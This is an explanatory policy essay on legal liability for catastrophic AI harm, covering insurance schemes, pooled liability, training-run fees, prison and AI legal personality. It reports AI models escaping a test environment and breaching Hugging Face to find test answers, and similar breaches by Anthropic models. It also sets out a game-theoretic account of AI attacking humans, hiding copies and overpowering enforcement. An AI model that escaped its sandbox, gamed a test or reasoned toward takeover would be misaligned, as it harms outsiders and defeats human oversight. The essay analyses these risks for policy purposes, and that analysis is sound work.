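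In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. But in 2026 he wrote that they were now appearing, and that relying mainly on penalties after the harm would become increasingly hard. He wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and that give independent experts the power to check that they do. Weil was still presenting liability as the "central pillar" of AI policy in February 2026, according to a talk announcement by Harvard College (2026).

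Weil would also turn to government approval if near misses proved rare, and Ramakrishnan would keep negligence law for the harms it can handle. So they disagree mainly about what to do now, while nobody knows how common near misses will be. Weil's approach is risky in the meantime, because people might learn that near misses are rare only when a catastrophe happens without one first.

### The Hugging Face breach

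In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test (Monroy 2026, *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*). The incident closely resembles Weil's clinical trial, since the models pursued a narrow goal by means nobody had authorised and did limited damage to an outsider.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CNN that the company had about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with a leading AI developer. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better cyber defences, and said talks were going well. The Russian technology site iXBT reported this in early August in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), and added that there was no word of a criminal investigation.

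On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do and wants a court to stop them from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry earlier that month (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*).

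Weil's formula applies only when a plaintiff has a loss of its own to claim. A court order could restrain OpenAI however much money it had, but would not by itself make the company pay for the risk it took. The chance of winning billions might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue. But if most of the award went to a safety fund, Hugging Face would have a reason to settle before judgment. A victim due to keep $1 billion of an $800 billion award would gain from any settlement above $1 billion, and a developer that settled for slightly more than that would save almost $799 billion.

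After OpenAI admitted the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Several near misses in one summer support Weil's view that they will be common, at least for hacking by AI agents. They are weaker evidence that near misses would precede a catastrophe caused by a system clever enough to wait until it could succeed.

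Anthropic might have been slower to look for harmful incidents if each one it found could have led to billions in damages. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead reserve the extra damages for developers that fail to look for such incidents or disclose them. A company that reported its own accident would then pay only ordinary damages. He doubts that even this would fully remove the incentive to avoid looking.

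## Can insurance, pooled liability or a state guarantee close the gap?

Instead of raising damages, lawmakers could make sure, before anything goes wrong, that more money is available to pay the damages each developer might owe. The money could come from the developer, an insurer, rival developers or the state.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

The simplest rule bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from a dangerous activity. Shavell showed in 2005 that this rule keeps out the people who would take the least care, but does not increase the care taken by those who still qualify. It also bars some people whose activity would do more good than harm. Since someone who owns almost enough to pay for the full harm is already almost as careful as someone who can pay in full, the best threshold is always lower than the full cost of the harm.

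Compulsory insurance can make people more careful. Shavell imagines someone with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If the law requires him to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, so he takes more of the harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead. He also gains more from being careful. Lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save him only $100 without insurance, but would cut his premium by $500. He would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it mostly covers harm he could otherwise leave unpaid.

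An insurer can lower the premium for someone who takes more care only if it can observe that care. If it can't, insurance makes people less careful. Someone with $200,000 who faces $100,000 in damages would have to pay only $20,000 of them himself if a policy covered the rest. If the damages are $1 million, an accident ruins him even with $500,000 of cover, but after paying a $30,000 premium he has only $170,000 left to lose. Shavell finds that when insurers can't observe care, a minimum asset rule may work better than compulsory insurance.

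A company can borrow against its expected profits to pay a premium, so a high premium doesn't have to stop a worthwhile project. Shavell concludes that companies whose accidents hurt outsiders should insure against the full harm if insurers can observe how careful they are. But commercial insurers could probably offer a developer no more than $20 billion of cover.

Suppose an insurer in the worked example sold $20 billion of cover and could observe care perfectly. The developer with $1 trillion to lose would spend about $20 million more on care, on top of the $2.3 billion it already spends, and the risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.098 per cent. A start-up with $20 billion to lose would still spend nothing, because a developer takes no care until it has more than $100 billion at stake. But it would have to pay a premium of $200 million, which might persuade it not to build the system. An insurer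 that covers so little of the harm has to improve care in other ways, such as inspecting developers and refusing to insure the careless ones.

### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The act requires reactor owners to carry insurance and caps what they owe for an accident. Each owner pays a yearly premium for $500 million of private cover per site, according to *Nuclear Insurance* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

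If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors must contribute up to $158.0 million per reactor. This second layer adds $15.0 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Owners pay it only after an accident. The American Nuclear Society notes that they can pay in yearly instalments and the amount changes with inflation every five years.

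The nuclear industry owes nothing above the cap set by the Price-Anderson Act. If damages exceed the cap, Congress must review the accident and take whatever action is necessary, according to the U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, so taxpayers might pay much of the rest. The estimated cost of the Fukushima disaster was about $153 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, more than nine times the American cap. Congress has extended the act to the end of 2065, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40 Year Extension for Price Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

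Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes similar rules for AI disasters and for events that could easily have become disasters. Liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the company that used its model. Insurers would then need to cover each disaster only once and could offer the developer a larger policy. The law would cap liability well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure it.

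Trout also expects insurance to correct developers' overconfidence, because the premium shows them an insurer's estimate of the risk before they build. Insurers tend to charge more when a risk is uncertain, because they are wary of underestimating it.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill has no cap and no insurance requirement, but it would let victims collect the full damages from any developer that contributed to the model. If one company built a model and another retrained it, the richer company might have to pay for both. That helps when at least one of them is rich, but adds nothing if a single company did all the work.

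Because there are only a few frontier developers, each would have to contribute far more than a reactor owner does. Six developers would owe $2.5 billion each to match the $15.0 billion second layer. The largest could afford much more. If each of the six owed $20 billion, the total would be $120 billion, almost enough to cover the damage from another Hurricane Katrina.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for AI losses too large for private insurers. Its main aim is to keep insurance available so that businesses keep adopting AI. A backstop would help compensate victims, but if developers paid nothing for it, or all paid the same price, it would give them no new reason to be careful.

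Nuclear insurers help monitor the plants they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of cover, employs engineers who inspect plants, and it adjusts premiums according to what they find. Utilities also buy insurance from a mutual they own, whose members must join an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body passed them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

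*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) partly credits insurers with making serious safety incidents at American reactors more than ten times rarer. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was regulating the same plants, so it is hard to separate the insurers' contribution from the regulator's.

### A specialised insurer for frontier developers

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* turns the nuclear precedent into a more detailed plan. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

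Only the few frontier developers would have to buy this insurance, and it would cover only specified catastrophes. Each policy would have a limit of at least about $2 billion and would have to cover biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude. Developers would pay annual premiums. After a disaster, the insurer would pay up to the policy limit and the developer would owe the rest. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover, so even the minimum would be a large increase.

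Trout thinks a broader requirement would achieve much less. If the law made thousands of companies each carry $100 million of insurance against every kind of AI harm, insurers would compete for customers, set prices roughly and wait to find out from claims which risks mattered, a poor way to learn about catastrophes.

He would also bar developers from using captives, insurance companies that insure only their own parent. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive could satisfy the requirement without any outsider examining the developer or disagreeing with its estimate of the risk.

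Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. He expects no insurer would sell a policy above about $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool and charge higher premiums if they do not.

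Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so they have a reason to inspect each other and to share the cost of safety research. Developers could also lend the mutual their engineers. But the mutual would be owned by the companies it was supposed to restrain. If all of them underestimated the risk, or all wanted to keep premiums low, it might charge too little. Trout would guard against this by requiring a high financial strength rating, which an insurer might lose if it undercharged.

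Even at a premium of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's reported revenue, which would hardly slow the company down. In the worked example, the developer with $1 trillion would spend only about $2 million more on care if it had another $2 billion at stake. The plan's value therefore depends almost entirely on the conditions the insurer sets for selling a policy. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not tested its models properly, and the developer could not legally operate without cover.

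Compulsory insurance also needs a clear liability rule. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. If a court found a developer not negligent, the developer's insurer would owe nothing, and an insurer that expected this would have little reason to inspect the developer.

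### Lessons from cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to improve security. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

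Insurers had poor data because companies did not report many attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password) and still have old accounts without it. Some insurers may have avoided keeping detailed records of attacks because people suing their customers could use the records as evidence.

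Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, where there is less data on past harm and experts disagree on how to make a model safe. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits now instead of waiting for insurers to improve safety.

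Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on several measures customers must adopt, including multi-factor authentication. He adds that an insurer can cheaply test an AI model by trying to make it misbehave, which it could not do with a working reactor. Such testing would help with faults it can reveal, but not with a system that behaves well whenever it is tested.

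He also argues that crude premiums are still useful. A premium based on a company's size rises as the company deploys its models more widely, so it may discourage excessive activity even if taking more care does not lower it. But premiums would have to be much larger than the $200 million in the example above to do this.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a new danger comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 years per reactor. The latest government report at the time put the rate at once every 20,000 years, and Trout says the insurers' figure proved much closer. But insurers could soon check their estimate, because with 95 reactors it implied an incident about every four years, whereas they could not check an estimate of one in a million for a disaster that happens only once.

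The two sides disagree less about specialised insurers than about the market as a whole. Trout notes that Schwarcz, in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, accepted that insurers that specialise in one industry can reduce losses. A bigger problem is how long an insurance market takes to mature. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify that customers were as secure as they claimed.

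### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. This does not need an insurance market. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails, by making other insurers contribute to its customers' claims. The other developers would pay nothing until after a disaster, and compensation would be limited to what the whole industry could pay.

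Suppose five developers have $200 billion each and one of them could cause $600 billion of harm. It would pay $200 billion, and its four rivals would pay $100 billion each. Under the worked example's formula, the risky developer spends $0.7 billion on care and leaves a 0.5 per cent risk. Friedman's rule doesn't change that directly, because the developer still has only $200 billion of its own to lose.

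The rivals, however, now expect to lose $2 billion between them. If the risky developer spent another $1.1 billion on care, the risk would fall to about 0.17 per cent and the rivals' expected losses would fall by $1.3 billion. They would gain from getting it to do this even if they paid for the extra care themselves. Friedman expects developers in this position to agree on safety standards and outside audits, and to share tools that make AI systems safer. He suggests an exemption from competition law to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

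The rivals would have to act together, though. Each would save only about $330 million, so none would pay $1.1 billion alone, and each would prefer the others to do the monitoring. They would also need access to the research of a competitor that guards it closely. Some might use safety demands to slow a company that was overtaking them.

Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, which Friedman would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they mostly measure company size. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same share, just as a company with better security often paid the same for cyber insurance.

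A company might also take more risks if it knew that others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make it spend everything it has first, so that it would be no better off than under ordinary liability. But he would consider exceptions, for example to save a developer close to a major safety breakthrough, because a less responsible company might otherwise buy its assets. Any developer in trouble could claim to be close to a breakthrough, and a developer that expected to survive would have less to lose. He suggests that rivals could lend the developer money instead of giving it.

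Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* also allows the rule to be combined with commercial insurance, so that rivals pay only after the insurance runs out. A pool of companies worth $10 trillion could, on paper, barely cover a million deaths at $10 million each, but a disaster on that scale might destroy most of the rivals' value too.

### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the state insure developers against disasters too large for any private insurer. A developer would pay a fee before each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover the harm if a disaster followed. The government would set the fee according to the risk, charging more for larger or more efficient runs.

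The United States once charged nuclear operators for a government guarantee, but it based the fee on each plant's maximum power output. An owner could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout wants the fee for AI developers to reflect the actual danger, so a government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and survey experts, including those at AI companies, about how likely each kind is.

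Experts might answer carelessly or dishonestly, and nobody could check a forecast of extinction against the result. Trout would therefore pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Its score is

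log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

and Prelec's full method adds a reward for accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 experts have to say whether a risk is one in a million or one in a billion. On average they predict that 25 per cent will choose one in a million, but 40 per cent do. Each of those 40 experts scores the natural logarithm of 40 ÷ 25, or 0.47. The other 60 each score the natural logarithm of 60 ÷ 75, or −0.22, even though they are the majority.

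The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is one in a million will expect more colleagues to hold that view than an expert who believes it is one in a billion would. She therefore expects her view to be more common than the group predicts, and she can expect to earn the most by giving it honestly. This holds only if she thinks most of the others will be honest too.

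AI developers have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests paying much more for good answers, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would also fine companies that colluded, reward people who reported them, and make sure most of the experts were independent.

Larger payments for honest answers would not be enough when the fee was very high. If a developer could halve an $80 billion fee by lying, it would take a payment of about $40 billion to make honesty worthwhile. Ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee would remove that reason to lie, but the developer could still exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees, so the independent experts' answers would matter most.

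Trout would use some of the money for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to fund, and the government would add money to those that several developers supported. Under the formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra. This favours research that many companies could use but none would want to fund alone.

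### Extinction and the price of a training run

All four designs could pay for more harm than a single developer could, but each has a limit.

| Design | Who pays | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Insurers, then all reactor owners | Premiums every year, further contributions after an accident | About $16.3 billion |
| Specialised insurer | The insurer, then the developer | Premiums every year, the rest after a disaster | About $2 billion or more, plus the developer's assets |
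| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its rivals | After a disaster | What the whole industry can pay |
| State indemnity | Developers through fees, then taxpayers | Fees before each training run, the rest after a disaster | What the state can pay |

If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, the damages would be 8,000 times what an industry worth $10 trillion could pay. Trout acknowledges that governments are also judgement-proof against this risk. But the state could charge developers a fee beforehand, which would be more a tax on risk than a form of insurance. Unlike damages, the fee would still affect developers, because the state could collect it while everyone was alive.

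To make a developer take the full harm into account, the fee has to equal the harm multiplied by its probability. The table shows the fee for the risk of extinction alone.

| Chance that one training run causes extinction | Fee | Compared with yearly revenue of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 80 million | $1 billion | 1.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | 114% |
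| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | 114 times |

In the worked example, this fee would lead the developer to take as much care as society wants. It would spend $13.6 billion on care, reducing the risk to one in 80 million, and pay a $1 billion fee. If it spent only $2.3 billion, the fee would be $80 trillion.

This works only if the fee falls when a developer takes more care, which is Shavell's condition for insurance. Trout recommends basing the fee on the size and efficiency of the training run. A careful developer and a careless one could pay the same for similar runs, and the fee would mainly discourage large runs. To reward care, the experts would have to judge each developer's precautions.

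If the risk were one in a billion, the fee would be a minor expense for a large developer. At one in a million, it would be $80 billion, which is more than OpenAI earns in a year, and the developer would owe it again for the next run. That would amount to a ban for almost every developer, though a company valued at more than $1 trillion might still raise the money for a single run if its investors expected an even larger profit.

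The fee therefore depends on a probability about which experts disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event was 5 per cent, and a tenth of them put it at 25 per cent or more. These figures are for AI as a whole. If 1,000 training runs shared a 5 per cent risk equally, each would carry a risk of one in 20,000 and a fee of $4 trillion. The government could use the Bayesian Truth Serum to help find out what experts really believe, but not whether they are right.

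A government that charged a fee developers could afford, such as $1 billion per training run, would be treating the risk as one in 80 million, whatever its experts said. If it charged $80 billion instead, some developers would be tempted to train without paying. A fine could not take more than they owned, so the government would have to find and stop those runs.

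## Can prison, dissolution or sanctions on the AI itself deter where money cannot?

A court can take only what a developer owns, but it can also send executives to prison or close the company. Some scholars have asked whether it could punish the AI system itself.

### The economic case for prison

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the state can save on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and punishing each one more. If one offender in ten pays a $1,000 fine, each offender expects to lose $100. The state could instead catch one in a hundred and fine them $10,000, for the same expected loss. But if offenders own only $10,000 each, the state can't cut back to catching one in a thousand, because they couldn't pay the $100,000 fine needed to keep the expected loss at $100.

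Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that could prevent $25,000 of pollution damage by spending $10,000. Pollution is hard to trace, so the firm has only a 5 per cent chance of being punished. The most it can expect to pay is $5,000, so it pollutes. The fine would have to be $500,000 for the firm to expect to pay for the full harm.

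The threat of prison can add deterrence when a person cannot pay a large enough fine. Shavell (1985) explains in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* that the fine needed to deter someone may exceed what they own, especially if they are likely to escape punishment. Suppose the owner of the polluting firm would give up $200,000 to avoid a prison term. A 5 per cent chance of prison then raises her expected loss by $10,000, to $15,000, so she pays for the precaution.

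A fine only moves money from one party to another, but prison uses up resources. The state has to build and run the prison, and the prisoner stops working and suffers. In one of Shavell's examples, a sentence that is as bad for the prisoner as losing 1,000 costs society 1,500 in total. He therefore thinks courts should imprison only people who are at fault. Under strict liability, they would also imprison people whose actions did more good than harm.

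### The limit on what prison can deter

Some people have so much to gain that no prison sentence will deter them. Shavell imagines someone who would gain 200 from an act that does 1,000 of harm, and for whom the worst possible sentence is as bad as losing 100. He will commit the act even if he is certain to be punished. Prison would also fail to deter an executive who expected to make $5 billion from the first superintelligent system and would pay at most $1 billion to avoid a life sentence.

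Each extra year in prison may also deter less than the one before. If the first year is a harm of 100 units and the second a harm of 50, a certain one-year sentence (100) deters more than a 50 per cent chance of two years (75). An unlikely catastrophe carries only a very small chance of prison, however long the sentence.

Prison is more effective because executives spend the shareholders' money on care but would serve the sentence themselves. In the worked example, the developer with $1 trillion at stake spends $2.3 billion on care. Suppose that one executive chooses the level of care, that she dreads life in prison as much as losing $1 billion, and that a court would certainly convict her after a catastrophe. If she owns 1 per cent of the company, each extra dollar of care costs her only one cent.

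| Share of the company she owns | Care she chooses | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.3 billion | 0.1% |
| 1% | $2.4 billion | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | $3.0 billion | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | $4.7 billion | 0.009% |

The threat of prison barely affects a founder who owns the whole company, but it strongly affects a hired manager with $100 million in shares. Even that manager spends far less on precautions than the $13.6 billion society would want. If she had only a 10 per cent chance of conviction, she would spend $3.0 billion. Shareholders who found her too cautious could also replace her with someone less afraid of prison.

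A life sentence is also no worse for someone who caused a million deaths than for someone who caused one. If the catastrophe kills the executive along with everyone else, or leaves no court to try her, the threat of prison adds nothing to what she already stood to lose. Prison can therefore add to deterrence mainly for disasters that cost more than the company owns but leave the courts working.

For larger disasters, the state would have to punish the dangerous act before any harm occurs, as it does with attempted murder. Shavell notes that a milder sentence can then be enough to deter, as can a smaller fine.

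### Dissolving the company

When a court dissolves a company, the company stops existing legally and its assets go first to creditors. If a disaster has already made the company bankrupt, dissolution takes nothing more from the owners.

Dissolution is a much stronger threat to a healthy company that has broken a rule or had a near miss. Shareholders in a developer valued at $1.4 trillion could lose hundreds of times the maximum European fine of $2.1 billion. But they would lose much less if the court sold the business whole and gave them the proceeds.

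Governments may hesitate to dissolve a developer. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice during the investigation of its client Enron. The firm stopped auditing public companies and lost almost all its staff, most of whom had nothing to do with the offence. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A government that relied on a developer's models would have even more reason to hesitate.

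A company that already faces dissolution also has no reason to avoid a worse offence. If hiding an accident and releasing a model that might kill millions both led to dissolution, a developer that had hidden an accident would lose nothing more by releasing the model. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for reserving harsher punishment for worse offences, so that offenders still have a reason to stop. It is one answer to a puzzle that Wilde describes in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, which is that Becker's argument seems to imply the highest possible sanction for every crime.

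Prison and dissolution can also prevent harm by stopping an offender from acting again, which economists call incapacitation. Shavell points out in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* that incapacitation can be worthwhile however unlikely punishment is, whereas deterrence may require a high chance of punishment. Closing a reckless developer after a near miss could prevent a catastrophe even if no threat would have deterred the developer. But its engineers could join a competitor, and another company could buy its model. The court would have to take control of the model as well as close the company, and do both before the catastrophe.

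### Making directors pay

Lawmakers could also make directors personally liable for harm their company can't pay for. Victims could then claim the directors' own wealth, but ten directors with $100 million each would add $1 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the $1 trillion already at stake in the worked example. The threat could still change their decisions more than that sum suggests, because most directors, like the executive in the table, own only a small part of the company.

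One advantage of prison over personal damages is that a director cannot pass her sentence on to anyone else. Companies often promise to cover their directors' legal costs and damages, and buy insurance to do so. Unless the law forbids this, the company and its insurer bear the liability instead of the director.

### Proving fault when a system does something unexpected

To convict an executive of a serious crime, prosecutors normally have to prove that she intended the harm, knowingly took an unjustified risk or was grossly careless. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) points out that people who build advanced AI may neither intend nor foresee what their systems do. This is especially likely if a system keeps learning after release, because its behaviour then depends on data its designers have never seen.

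Developers now publish warnings about their own models, which might help prosecutors. But a general warning that AI could be catastrophic doesn't prove that an executive knew a particular model was dangerous. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A jury might not call a one-in-a-million risk of extinction substantial, even though the expected harm is $80 billion in the earlier calculation.

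The Fukushima prosecutions had a similar difficulty. In 2008, TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site. A Tokyo court nevertheless acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, because it found that they could not reasonably have foreseen such a large tsunami. Japan's Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in 2025.

Lawmakers can remove the need to prove intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rat-contaminated food in a warehouse. Prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. He was fined $250. A long prison sentence on the same basis would be much harder to justify, and Shavell's argument about the cost of prison also counts against such a sentence.

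A court needs to know more to imprison those at fault than to impose strict liability, because it has to decide how likely the harm was and whether the benefits justified the risk. The threat of prison could also make executives even more reluctant to investigate dangers, which is the problem Ramakrishnan sees with liability in general.

### What past prosecutions suggest

Executives rarely go to prison for industrial disasters. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the mining company's chief executive, of conspiring to break safety rules. The offence was only a misdemeanour, and the judge sentenced him to one year in prison. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, prosecutors charged two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges.

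These cases show how hard it is to convict senior executives. They don't show how many accidents the threat of prison prevented, because nobody counts the disasters that managers averted for fear of a trial.

Evidence from ordinary crime suggests that punishment deters. Shavell cites studies in which crime rose during police strikes and tax evasion fell when authorities did more audits. Other studies found small effects, perhaps because offenders misjudge their chances of punishment or care little about a distant prison term. Many studies also fail to separate deterrence from incapacitation. The people affected by police strikes and tax audits can see how often others get caught, whereas an executive deciding whether to release a new AI system has almost no previous cases to learn from.

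### Kovač on autonomous AI and legal personality

Kovač thinks AI makes the judgement-proof problem worse because a system may develop in ways its designers did not intend. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (Kovač, 2021) uses "autonomous AI" for systems that learn by themselves, make their own decisions and are not fully under human control. If such a system caused a disaster nobody had planned for, the companies responsible might be unable to pay, so liability would neither deter them nor compensate victims. Kovač concludes that governments need efficient safety regulation before the harm occurs. *Judgement Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (Kovač, 2020) applies the same approach to superintelligent systems.

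In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Kovač opposes this new legal personality and would keep AI within existing legal categories.

The earlier evidence from shipping and taxis supports his caution. Suppose a developer set up an AI system as a legal person with $1 million in its account, and the system did $1 billion of harm. If the victims could sue only the system, they would recover 0.1 per cent of their losses. The developer would be protected even if it could easily pay in full, so it would have less reason to make the system safe.

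### Punishing a machine

Asaro also doubts that legal personality would solve the problem, because a court would have to decide whom or what to punish. One copy of a program might cause harm while thousands of identical copies kept running. If the law treated each copy as a separate person, deleting the guilty one might change nothing. Treating all copies as one person could mean that a single offence shuts down a service millions of people use. A court would also need to know what the system would count as a punishment.

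In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and Sarch consider cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no identifiable person has committed a crime. They take the idea of punishing the AI more seriously than Asaro does, because the law already convicts corporations, which have no minds of their own. But they conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better than punishing the AI.

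Punishing an AI system could still deter its owner. If a court ordered a developer to delete a model that had cost $1 billion to train, the developer would lose the model whether or not the model could care about being deleted. But the sanction works like a fine, so it has the same limits.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want the law to influence AI systems directly. They consider systems that are at least as capable as humans, can plan, and have goals their makers did not want. Under current law such a system is property, so its owner can shut it down or retrain it at any time, and has a strong reason to replace it with a more obedient one. A system that already expects this has nothing more to lose, so the threat of punishment cannot deter it.

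They describe the situation as a game in which humans and the AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore the AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both would do better if neither attacked. But whatever the other side does, each gains by attacking, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

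An agreement not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose instead giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, which it could use for its own goals. A court could enforce a contract of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades both sides have gained more than the 5,000 either could have won by attacking.

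Once an AI owned property, courts could also fine it or ban it from some kinds of business, with small penalties for small offences. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would not give these systems a right to copy themselves or a right to broad privacy, because either could help a system become too powerful to control.

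Their main evidence that trade prevents conflict comes from humans. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. But people on both sides of such conflicts are about equally capable, and none of them can make thousands of copies of themselves.

The result also depends on the AI expecting trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving future gains less weight) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if there is a 0.1 per cent chance after each trade that trading will end for good, the AI can expect to gain only 3,000 in total, however patient it is. In this example, trading is worth more than a successful attack only if that chance is below 0.06 per cent.

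Even then, if each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the better choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to show they intend to cooperate by granting these rights while AI systems are still weak. The proposal would have little influence on a system with only a short-term goal, such as the one in Weil's clinical trial example, because such a system would have no use for property later.

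Kovač's objection to legal personality and Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights are partly about different problems, since Kovač is concerned with the developer's incentives and Salib and Goldstein with the AI's. A law could let an AI own property and still hold its developer liable for harm the AI does. But a developer that no longer controlled the AI or kept its earnings would have a stronger argument that it should not have to pay, just as parents usually don't have to pay for harm done by their adult children.

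### Systems that can evade or overpower enforcement

Fining an AI system raises the same problem as Becker's argument. Suppose a system gains $10 million by secretly breaking a rule and regulators catch one breach in a hundred. The fine would have to be $1 billion to deter it. If the system owned only $50 million, it would be judgement-proof too. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a breach helped the system gain uncontrollable power, but for the most dangerous breaches the penalty could exceed everything the system owned. A system that could hide copies of itself or hold money through human partners would be even harder to punish.

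The AI would still have future trade to lose, and war would also destroy resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of the world's resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, it could expect about 98 per cent. Humans could then offer it a better deal only by keeping less than 2 per cent.

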